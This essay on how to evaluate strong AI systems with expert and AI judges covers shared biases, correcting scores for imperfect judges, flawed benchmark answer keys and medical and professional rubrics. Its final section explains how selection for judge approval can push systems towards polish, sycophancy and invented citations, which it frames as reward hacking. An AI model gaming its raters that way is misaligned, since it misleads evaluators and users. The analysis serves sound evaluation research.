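Judges who share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, will often agree. In a 2022 experiment at NeurIPS, described by the Peer Review Congress, people who assessed the quality of reviews were biased by the reviews' length. AI systems can easily write long answers, so a similar bias could affect how experts judge them.

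The 2014 papers allow a rough comparison of agreement with accuracy because Cortes and Lawrence analysed their citations seven years later. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 with each other. Among all the papers the conference accepted, scores had a correlation of 0.05 with later citations (measured on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. For rejected papers the correlation was 0.22. The reviewers therefore agreed with each other far better than they predicted citations of accepted papers, although citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which leaves less room for a correlation to appear.

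Reviewers can agree without being accurate, and this is easier to see with AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers can be more consistent than human ones. This may be because the AI reviewers reason in similar ways. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers' points matched about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Schmitt and colleagues noticed that different AI models sometimes took the same false shortcut in a proof, and a reader could mistake this agreement for confirmation.

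A larger panel removes only part of the error. Suppose that all the judges share an error of typical size s, and that each also makes a random error of typical size r. The average of n judges then has a typical error of

√(s² + r²/n).

If s is 3 points and r is 4, a single judge is typically off by 5 points. Averaging four judges' scores reduces the error to 3.6 points, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 3.2, but no number of judges can reduce it below 3. As with Goldberg's psychologists, averaging cancels the random errors, because some judges are too generous where others are too harsh, but it doesn't remove the error they share.

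The NeurIPS scores suggest that reviewers on the same committee shared some of their errors. Each committee had at least three reviewers per paper. If their personal opinions had been independent, averaging three of them should have produced a correlation between the committees of about

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75.

The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers. The correlation may have fallen short because reviewers discussed papers within their committee and influenced each other's scores. Their agreement would then have made the committee look more reliable than it was.

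Trying to increase agreement can even do harm. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if a committee will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because a committee that repeats the same mistake keeps rejecting the same kind of paper. A panel trained to agree that a correct answer should look familiar would reject every answer like the unit distance construction. To find such an error, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as how the experts do on answers already known to be right or wrong.

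## Estimating the errors that experts miss or invent

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 980 are right, and an expert checks them all with a detection rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 5%. The expert rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 49 of the 980 right ones, so only 12 of the 61 rejections are correct. The expert accepts the other 939 answers, including 8 wrong ones, and the evaluator reports an accuracy of 93.9% when the true figure is 98%.

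If the developers raise the true accuracy to 99.5% and the expert's two rates stay the same, the measured figure rises only to about 94.7%. The system makes a quarter as many errors, but its score has gone up by less than a percentage point. Two random samples of 1,000 answers would often differ by that much by chance. Even a perfect system would score only 95%, because the expert would still reject one correct answer in twenty.

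The score can even fall as the system improves, so anyone who chose between two versions by their scores would then keep the worse one. For example, if the better answers also look stranger to the expert, the false rejection rate might rise from 5% to 7%, and the measured accuracy would drop to 92.7%.

### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the expert's two rates can work back to the true accuracy. Write a for the true accuracy, m for the measured accuracy, s for the detection rate and f for the false rejection rate. The expert accepts a share 1 − f of the correct answers and a share 1 − s of the wrong ones, so

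m = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − s).

Collecting the terms that contain a gives m = (1 − s) + a(s − f), and therefore

a = (m + s − 1) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.939 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.539 / 0.55 = 0.98, which is the true accuracy.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from an AI judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) extends it to human experts, whose verdicts are also imperfect.

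The correction becomes unstable when s is close to f, because it divides by the difference between them. If the two are equal, the expert rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, so no formula can recover the accuracy from the verdicts.

With a very strong system, the correction can fail even if the expert is fairly good. The reason is easier to see in the version for the system's error rate:

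share of answers that are wrong = (share rejected − f) / (s − f)

In the example this is (6.1% − 5%) / 55% = 2%. The whole estimate depends on the 1.1 points by which the expert's rejections exceed the false rejection rate. A small mistake about f ruins it, while a large mistake about s does little harm:

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false rejection rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
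| 60% (true) | 5% (true) | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 3% | 5.4% |
| 60% | 7% | −1.7% |

Negative estimates like the last one also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended items were really in a catalogue. For films, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction can only rescale the number of flags, so it could not recover any of these defects.

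Kim and colleagues used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms, and the researchers estimated its error rates from 164 labelled pairs. It had wrongly matched 3 of the 94 labelled pairs that were different, or 3.2%. Whenever it matched a smaller share of the pairs being studied, the corrected figure was negative, and the researchers set it to zero. Such a zero means that the method couldn't detect any agreement, but there may still have been some.

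### How many verdicts it takes

Choi and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the uncertainty of the corrected accuracy. If the expert judges n of the system's answers, and the evaluator measures f on n₁ answers known to be correct and s on n₀ answers known to be wrong, then

variance of a ≈ [m(1 − m)/n + a²f(1 − f)/n₁ + (1 − a)²s(1 − s)/n₀] / (s − f)².

If the experts in the worked example judge 1,000 of the system's answers, plus 200 answers known to be correct and 50 known to be wrong, the corrected accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the system's error rate of 2%. Most of that standard error comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about f. Reducing it to half a percentage point would take about 18,000 verdicts on the system's answers and another 18,000 on answers known to be correct. With a slower check that was always right,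 about 800 answers would be enough. So when a system is rarely wrong, an evaluator does better with a few hundred very careful judgements than with thousands of quick ones.

Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI judges. Eight models marked one another's answers to a multiple-choice test, which gave 56 pairings of a judge with a model. The researchers compared using human labels to measure the judge's error rates with using them to check the model's answers directly. Measuring the judge's error rates took fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second test that included images. One judge was correct on about 84% of the answers it marked, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking directly. The model it was judging was correct about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

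### Measuring the expert's two rates

An evaluator can measure the detection rate, s, by planting an error in each of a set of answers known to be right and mixing them in with the system's real output. If the expert rejects 30 of 50 altered answers, the estimate of s is 60%, give or take about 14 points. That is precise enough to correct a strong system's score, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many dangerous errors get through.

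A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than the system's own. Someone who plants an error usually changes one thing, such as a sign or a dose, so the rest of the answer no longer fits. When a system makes the mistake itself, the later steps tend to follow from it, so the answer is consistent. First Proof's referees found that AI proofs were often vaguest at the hardest step, and a person planting an error in a hurry would not put it there. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI monitors can find faults in written reasoning. They used only mistakes that models had made unprompted, because an inserted flaw need not resemble the errors models make.

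An evaluator can do the same with confirmed errors from the system or its recent predecessors, though there may not be many for a strong system. Somebody also managed to catch these errors, so a detection rate measured on them is probably still too high.

The number of planted errors also matters, because experts who keep seeing wrong answers come to expect them and look harder. But if the evaluator keeps errors at their real rate of 2%, testing the expert on 50 of them takes about 2,500 answers. Most evaluators will have to plant enough errors to exceed that rate and accept that the experts will be somewhat more alert than usual.

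Measuring the false rejection rate requires answers known to be correct. Proofs that have passed a proof checker work well, as do chess moves from an endgame tablebase. A hundred such answers are not enough. If the expert rejects 5 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and over that range the estimated error rate in the worked example runs from 7% to well below zero. The verified answers should also be as unfamiliar as the system's own. Human proofs mixed in with machine proofs would mostly use methods the referees know, so they would understate how often referees reject correct proofs that use unfamiliar methods.

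The most direct approach is to judge some of the answers again with more time, other experts and any test that applies. In the worked example, the evaluator would start with all 61 objections and find that 12 are sound, which is enough to remove the 49 false rejections from the score. The missed errors are harder to find because only 8 of the 939 accepted answers are wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted answers has about a 40% chance of containing none of the 8. The evaluator would have to re-judge about 290 to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

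Re-judging only the answers about which the system was least confident would miss its confident mistakes, so Choi and colleagues divide the answers into groups by stated confidence, draw a random sample from every group, and weight each group by its size. This gives an unbiased estimate even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated. They tried the method on GPT-5.5's answers to the multiple-choice test. With 200 checked answers, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally larger samples, and by 4.6 points when every group got a sample of the same size.

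### Errors that experts miss together

Adding a second expert helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of two experts misses 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss

0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 28%.

Experts may miss many of the same errors even if they have never talked to each other or trained together, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy, so that each expert misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 70%. Each expert then misses 40% overall. Two experts would both miss 25%, compared with 16% if their misses were independent, and three would all miss about 17%, compared with 6%.

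Adding a second expert also increases false rejections. If two experts each wrongly reject 5% of correct answers independently, and an answer fails when either objects, the pair will reject nearly 10% of correct answers, or about 96 of the 980 in the worked example. A second expert is therefore worth adding only if someone then examines the objections.

An evaluator can measure how much two experts' misses overlap by giving them the same planted errors. If each misses 20 of 50 and their misses are independent, they should have about 8 misses in common. If they have 14 in common, their misses have a correlation of 0.5. This test reveals only blind spots that the person planting the errors doesn't share.

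Two experts' findings can also provide an estimate of how many errors remain. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from ecologists, who mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Say that one expert finds 12 errors in a set of answers, a second finds 10 without seeing the first list, and 8 are on both lists. The second expert found 8 of the first expert's 12, or two-thirds. If that expert also found two-thirds of all the errors, then 10 is two-thirds of the total, and

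total errors ≈ 12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the experts have found 14 errors, so about one remains. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If both experts had found 7 of the same errors, the estimated total would have been 17.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 errors, and 5 are of a kind that neither expert can recognise. The two could find the other 15 as before, with the same overlap, and the estimate would still be 15. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when some errors are merely harder to find. With 10 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and the miss rates given above, each expert would find 12 on average and they would share 9. The estimate would be 12 × 12 / 9 = 16 instead of 20. Both experts find most of the easy errors, so the overlap is large and makes them look more thorough than they are.

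Unsound objections inflate the estimate. Two experts seldom invent the same error, so these objections lengthen both lists without adding much to the overlap. The evaluator should therefore have someone confirm each objection before counting it, and treat the resulting estimate as the smallest plausible number of errors.

The difficulty remains when the second reviewer is an AI judge. Choi and colleagues show how to estimate an AI judge's error rates from human labels that are sometimes wrong, but their method assumes that the judge and the human err independently given the true answer. If the same polished argument fools both, their agreement will make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

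### When the answer key was wrong

All these methods need some answers that have already been judged correct or incorrect, and experts have often made these judgements wrongly. In *TheoPhysEval*, the answer key came from the physicists who had supplied the problems. GPT-6 Astra was finally marked wrong on one problem, but at first it appeared to have failed several more. The organisers went back to the physicists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions to those problems. After they corrected the errors, all of Astra's answers to them were right. The test had only 50 problems, so each error in the key had lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

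Some of the remaining questions in *TheoPhysEval* were also ambiguous. Two left a convention unspecified. An automated analysis revealed this only after the final runs, so the organisers accepted every convention the systems had used. The one problem Astra failed was to find the equation behind a plotted curve, and the intended solution depends on a slightly playful reading of the question.

Several groups have audited Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, competing for a share of $500,000, according to Epoch AI. The exam accepted a question only if leading AI models had failed it. This rule selects for hard questions, but also for questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other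 950. The rule keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so about a fifth of the questions in the finished exam have wrong keys. If the models can answer 95% of the sound questions, that share rises to about half.

Reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, got the 29% figure by comparing the answers with the published literature. The exam's makers later ran their own check and put the figure at 18%.

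For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, so not every revised question had a wrong answer key. After the revisions, AI models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the items whose question or answer had changed, and by 7 to 10 points on the whole exam. Experts made the final decisions after seeing several AI models' answers, which may have biased the new keys towards the models.

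*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the 98 questions, out of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in up to five attempts each. Physicists attributed 86 of the failures to the question or its answer key, 4 to the automatic grader and only 8 to the model. One key gave a negative number for the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, because its author had made an arithmetic error in the last line. After the researchers removed the 86 faulty questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

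That corrected score is probably too high. Ansari and colleagues re-judged only the answers that had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any question on which the model and the key made the same mistake. The model had also solved 104 of the 116 questions they kept while the audit was still under way. On two other physics benchmarks, however, they reviewed every question they took on, whatever the model had answered, and found faults in 30 of 50 and 21 of 56, so reviewing only the failures can't explain the faults they found there.

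The auditors could also be wrong. In the four benchmarks where they re-judged failures, pairs of reviewers examined 196 of the cases and disagreed about the cause in 56 (28.6%). A third review settled these disagreements. Reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary assessment of each case, which could have biased both members of a pair in the same direction.

Yeadon and colleagues found a much lower figure for the same exam. Of the 99 physics questions they examined closely, 16 had a key that was incorrect or physically impossible. They had selected only questions with one exact answer and several steps of reasoning, and the 16 excludes questions that were merely ambiguous, which Ansari and colleagues counted as faulty. Even at this lower rate, a system that answered everything correctly would score about 84%, and a system could score much higher only by repeating the experts' mistakes.

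Evaluators can find some of these errors with little effort by rechecking questions where nearly all AI models disagree with the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of statistical reasoning, gave existing statistics exams to several models and checked the original materials for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered "correctly". This check found two questions with wrong keys in a high-school exam. Most of the other flagged questions were difficult, or depended on images or on other questions, so disagreement with the models is a reason to recheck the key but not to change it.

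When a system and the answer key disagree, the evaluator can show both answers to a new expert without saying which is which, so the expert can't defer to either source. The same expert should also answer a random sample of the questions on which the system and the key agree, before seeing the shared answer.

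## Judging medical advice and other professional work

A physician can rarely check a colleague's advice as decisively as a physicist can check an answer key by redoing the calculation. Several treatments may be reasonable, and the patient's recovery depends on much besides the advice. Contracts, marketing plans and budget memos are also hard to judge, because no proof can settle whether they are good and their results come late, if anyone records them at all.

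Evaluators in these fields rely on professional opinion, which they collect in three main ways. They can have experts write criteria and mark each answer against them. They can show a professional the AI's work and a colleague's, without labels, and ask which is better. Or they can ask the person who would use the work whether they would accept it.

### Marking answers against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how AI systems answer health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, one might be that the answer sends the user to an emergency department.

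Writing a rubric in advance keeps graders from changing their standards to suit an answer they like. But a rubric gives no credit for a good idea that its writers didn't think of, and it can let strengths cancel out a dangerous mistake. Suppose a rubric offers 50 points. A thorough answer earns 45 but loses 10 for recommending a harmful dose, which leaves 35. A brief, safe answer earns 30 and ranks lower.

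*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. This stops a poor answer from earning credit for a few easy criteria, but a thorough answer that recommends a harmful dose would still score well. To prevent that, a rubric needs a cap like the ones in *ProofLoom*, so that one dangerous error limits the total score.

Longer answers also have an advantage because they can meet more criteria just by mentioning more things. This is presumably why OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement adjusts scores for length on a related test, HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5%.

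To check HealthBench's grading, its makers had physicians judge whether responses met particular criteria, and the physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements. Nearly every case, defined as one criterion applied to one response, had exactly two graders, and by a simple count they agreed on 77.5% of cases. The earlier range is probably lower because it comes from a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones. Since 77% of verdicts were "met", two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

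Graders' disagreements were linked to unclear or incomplete conversations more than to the uncertainty of medicine itself. A separate group of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, 13.4% of those where the medical question was unsettled, and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty.

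So an evaluator can reduce disagreement by giving graders fuller cases, though perhaps not by much, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Fuller cases would also make the test less realistic, because real users leave things out and a good assistant asks for what is missing. Physicians disagreed most on criteria about seeking context, at 30.0%.

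Replacing the harshest and most generous graders would hardly reduce disagreement either, because differences in leniency between physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves.

### When physicians grade diagnoses and treatment plans

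*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) brings together 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers in seven studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models and covered several kinds of clinical task. AI models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The table shows the result for the best of three leading commercial models on each task, with kappa in brackets.

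| Task | Physicians with each other | Best AI judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 92% (0.68) | GPT-5, 87% (0.65) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% (0.92) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68% (0.80) |
| Managing a patient's treatment | 95% (0.90) | Claude Opus 4.6, 84% (0.88) |
| Writing consultation notes | 77% (0.83) | Claude Opus 4.6, 82% (0.81) |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 88% (0.66) | Claude Opus 4.6, 91% (0.77) |

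Here, two scores agree if they are within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 5 for the two diagnosis tasks, or within 10% of the maximum for the other tasks. The kappa is weighted so that large differences count much more than small ones.

The two measures rank the tasks differently. On the 19-point rubric, physicians had their lowest percent agreement but their highest kappa. They often differed by two points or more, which counted as disagreement, but they tended to give higher scores to the same answers. The 67% agreement is therefore consistent with physicians agreeing about which answers were good. The 88% agreement on emergency patients is weaker evidence than it would be under a stricter test, because a tolerance of one point is generous on a short scale.

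By percent agreement, the best AI judge matched the physicians on three of the five tasks. On one of those three, the 19-point rubric, Gemini's kappa was clearly lower than the physicians'. The comparison also slightly favours the AI judges. Buckley and colleagues used single scores to compare physicians with one another, but compared each AI judge with the physicians' agreed or average score where there was one, which should contain less individual noise.

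An evaluator can't fix an AI judge's scores with a single correction for harshness. The average score Claude gave was 17 percentage points below the physicians' average on the published cases but 4 points above it on the emergency cases. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini and the physicians both gave 74% on average, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A study's conclusion could therefore depend on which of these judges it used.

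Buckley and colleagues got more consistent results by training a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. It matched or exceeded the physicians' percent agreement on three tasks. But PrecepTron learned to grade as those physicians did, including any biases they had, so its agreement with them does not show that their scores were correct.

### High marks after forty words

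Buckley and colleagues also used PrecepTron to test the rubrics. They showed GPT-5 only the beginning of each case and graded its answer as if it had read the whole case. The published cases typically run to about 1,080 words. After reading at most about 40 words, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its list of ten in 42% of cases and ranked it first in 12%.

GPT-5 scored at least 80% of the maximum on the 19-point rubric in all four cases, given only a short opening description of each. One described a 63-year-old woman who felt increasingly tired. GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency or depression. She had pernicious anaemia, which wasn't on the list, but the answer still scored well because the rubric gives points for orderly reasoning as well as for the correct diagnosis.

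PrecepTron was probably too lenient in places. It gave full marks to a list of three heart-rhythm diagnoses for a patient who actually had an abnormal passage between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart. Even so, the experiment suggests that a system can earn a high score with sensible generic advice, without taking in new facts or revising its first impression, which are much of what a physician does. An evaluator can run the same check on any rubric by removing information the answer should depend on. If the score barely falls, the rubric isn't measuring whether the system used that information.

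### Blind comparison with a professional's work

A blind comparison needs no list of criteria, so judges can reward something that nobody anticipated. The largest example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide presentations. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation saw the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour.

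In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with the human professional. The latest scores are much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these figures count ties, so graders preferred GPT-5.5's work outright in less than 84.9% of comparisons. OpenAI didn't include GDPval in its September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra.

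Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Picking each winner by coin toss would give 50%. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced the professional graders with AI judges, and pairs of those judges gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, which measures only their consistency.

Removing labels doesn't fully hide who did the work. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

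Presentation also affected the grades. Graders particularly liked Claude's layout and GPT-5's accuracy, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, avoid odd characters and write less, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, but they also told it to check for correctness, so formatting may not explain the whole gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that models did better on spreadsheets and slides than on plain text, and suggests that attractive design may have won over some graders. But the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so the models may just have been worse at those jobs.

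GDPval also leaves out much of a professional's job, because each request contains nearly everything needed to carry it out. In one experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

### Executive questions and their checklists

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, reached a much less flattering conclusion about AI. Their company, Sovrano AI, had 47 experts write 413 questions about European business decisions, based on cases they had worked on. The experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers. The expert who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts then scored every answer on general qualities such as reasoning, marked it against the checklist, and ranked it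 against the others.

An answer "solved" a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9%, and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. Experts also wrote answers to 33 of the questions, and other experts graded these without knowing that people had written them. The human answers had a solve rate of 92.4%.

GPT-5.5 therefore looks at least as good as a professional in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, but far worse than one in EuroExec. The tasks and professionals differ, but the way EuroExec made its checklists probably explains part of the gap.

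The people who wrote the 33 human answers had also written the checklists for those questions, so it is unsurprising that they met 94.9% of the criteria. Fable 5 met 54.8% on the same questions. The humans scored only slightly higher on general quality, with 4.33 out of 5 compared with 4.04 for Fable 5. The researchers had also made the writers revise each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a weaker AI model met no more than 60% of the criteria. This could produce questions that need real insight, but a writer could also reach the 60% limit by adding requirements that nobody else would guess.

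In one published example, the task is to write a one-page memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. The author's checklist for grading the memo includes a breakdown of investment by year and component, and a comparison of labour costs with and without the expansion, neither of which is requested in the question. The two graders gave an AI's memo similar scores on the checklist, 2 and 1.5 out of 8, but disagreed sharply about its general quality, with average scores of 4.2 and 1.8 out of 5.

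Graders ranked the 33 human answers first 74% of the time, which is better evidence that the humans did something right. But these graders had also marked those answers against the checklists, which may have influenced their rankings. Across all the questions, two graders' rankings had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.34, so they put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time.

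### Would the user accept it?

An evaluator can also ask whether the person who needs the work would use it, instead of scoring it against a checklist or comparing it with a human's. Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and asked other professionals how bad it was. In about 23% of the ratings, the new grader thought the AI's work was better than the human's. In roughly half, it was usable but weaker. The other 29% called it bad, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, as a wrong diagnosis would be. So about seven in ten ratings treated the losing work as usable. A win rate counts all of this work as losses, whether the failure was catastrophic or the defeat was narrow.

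The 23% is no reason to raise GPT-5's score, since the researchers sent only its losses for a second opinion. Other graders would presumably have reversed some of its wins too.

In software, the person whose acceptance matters is often a *maintainer*, who is responsible for a project's code and decides which changes to merge. Automated tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Code can pass them all and still duplicate something the project already has, or be too tangled to change safely later. A maintainer may notice these problems, but may also reject sound code because its style is unfamiliar.

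To interpret a maintainer's rejections, an evaluator needs to mix the AI's changes with human programmers' changes that the project has already accepted, with the programmers' names removed. If maintainers would merge 50% of the AI's changes and 95% of the human ones, the AI's code has a problem or appears to have one. If they would merge only 60% of the human changes, most of the rejections probably come from the maintainers' strictness or inconsistency.

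User acceptance is also a flawed measure, because users can judge only what they notice. A patient may accept reassuring advice that delays a diagnosis, and a busy maintainer may merge code that contains a hidden security flaw.

### Telling worse work from unfamiliar work

An expert may prefer a colleague's answer to an AI's because it is better or just because it is closer to what the profession is used to, and may prefer the AI's because it is better or only because it is better presented. The evaluator can't tell which from the preference alone, and so has to vary one factor, such as the presentation, and see whether the preference changes.

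To measure the effect of presentation, an editor can put the human's content into the AI's layout and the AI's content into the human's. Suppose the AI wins 60% of the original comparisons, and its content wins 45% after the swap. If layout made no difference, the AI's content would still win 60%, and if only layout mattered, it would win 40%. If the two effects are additive, layout added 7.5 percentage points to the AI's original win rate and content added only 2.5. The editor must avoid correcting or introducing errors during the swap.

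Adding a second human is the most useful way to check for the influence of professional habit. EuroExec could have had an expert who hadn't seen the checklist answer the same questions. If that expert met 90% of the criteria, the checklist would reflect knowledge that experts share and the models lack. If the expert met only 55%, about the same as Fable 5, the checklist would mostly reflect what one author happened to have in mind. GDPval could also include a second professional's work in each comparison, to show how often an ordinary colleague beats the first professional.

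As with chess moves, specific objections help because someone can test them. If an expert objects that the cash-flow total omits the March loan payment, anyone can check the spreadsheet. "This isn't how we would structure it" may be a good objection, but it doesn't show that the work would fail.

Only outcomes can show whether an unfamiliar approach works. *ClinConsensus* notes that most HealthBench conversations are model-generated, so there is usually no patient to follow. Many of the cases Buckley and colleagues used have a known final diagnosis, which can be used to check the system's diagnosis but not its treatment plan. A stronger study would randomly assign consenting patients to care with or without the AI's advice, have physicians rate the advice before anyone knew the results, and test whether highly rated advice led to better recoveries. In software, a team could merge some of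 the rejected changes into a copy of the project and count the bugs over the next six months.

### When professional standards are the point

Departing from professional habit is sometimes itself a fault. An auditor needs to find the figures where accountants normally put them, and a night-shift nurse has to understand a discharge note without phoning its author. In such work, "good" largely means what experts agree is good, so their consensus is a sensible standard even for a system that knows more than they do.

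*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that expert standards are needed because ordinary raters can't tell whether health advice or an analysis of a foreign crisis is sound, and AI companies can't credibly grade their own products. Goldfarb and Hall's company, Forum AI, builds automated judges from experts' reasoning. No measurement can settle whether an AI's answer about the news is neutral, but two experts judging neutrality by Forum AI's written standards reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

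The argument is convincing for neutrality but weaker for claims about the world. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that intelligence analysis may offer experts the regular patterns and feedback they need, although Shanteau, whom they cite, listed intelligence analysts among the experts who did poorly. When experts still disagree after careful discussion, Goldfarb and colleagues put the question to a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. This produces a usable label but hides the disagreement among informed people.

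The experts on a panel can also all make the same mistake, for example by relying on an outdated guideline they all learned. To guard against this, an evaluator can ask the experts separately whether the work meets the standards of their profession and whether they expect it to succeed. Agreement among them can largely settle the first question. Their answer to the second is a forecast, which the evaluator should record with a date and compare with the outcome.

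## Guarding against answers that convince but are wrong

Tired experts pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. Two other causes of error, *selection* and *deference*, mainly lead experts to pass wrong answers. Selection occurs because developers train and choose AI systems for judges' approval, so the systems drift towards whatever judges reward, including errors that judges can't see. Deference occurs when experts know that a system is usually right and tend to go along with it, even when the evidence in front of them points the other way. Experts share the resulting errors, so a larger panel helps little.

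### Picking the best-rated answer

Imagine that a system writes 100 answers to one question and a judge picks the answer they rate highest. The judge means to rate quality but also responds to polish, such as fluent prose, neat layout and a confident tone:

rating = quality + polish

If quality and polish vary independently along bell curves, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated answer will have an average rating of about 3.54, with quality and polish each contributing 1.77. A judge who saw only quality would pick an answer with an average quality of 2.51. The judge in the example still gets a better answer than average, but half of the apparent improvement is polish.

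In general, the share of the improvement that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of polish).

This is a problem for anyone judging a very strong system, because its answers are nearly all good and so differ little in quality. If polish has three times the standard deviation of quality, only a tenth of the improvement in ratings is a real improvement in quality. Selection can even lower quality when quality and polish conflict, for example when an explanation reads better without an awkward exception. An error that the judge can't see doesn't lower an answer's rating, and an invented statistic may raise it.

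Much AI training works like this selection repeated many times. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, developers build a *reward model* that predicts those ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the system to score well on it. This can reward misleading answers without anyone intending to deceive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biases in people's preferences tilt the reward, and then the system's behaviour, towards agreeing with the user. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points to invented references as an unusually clear example of the problem. Raters have to check the references to tell whether an answer is really sourced, and preference collection usually leaves out this laborious step.

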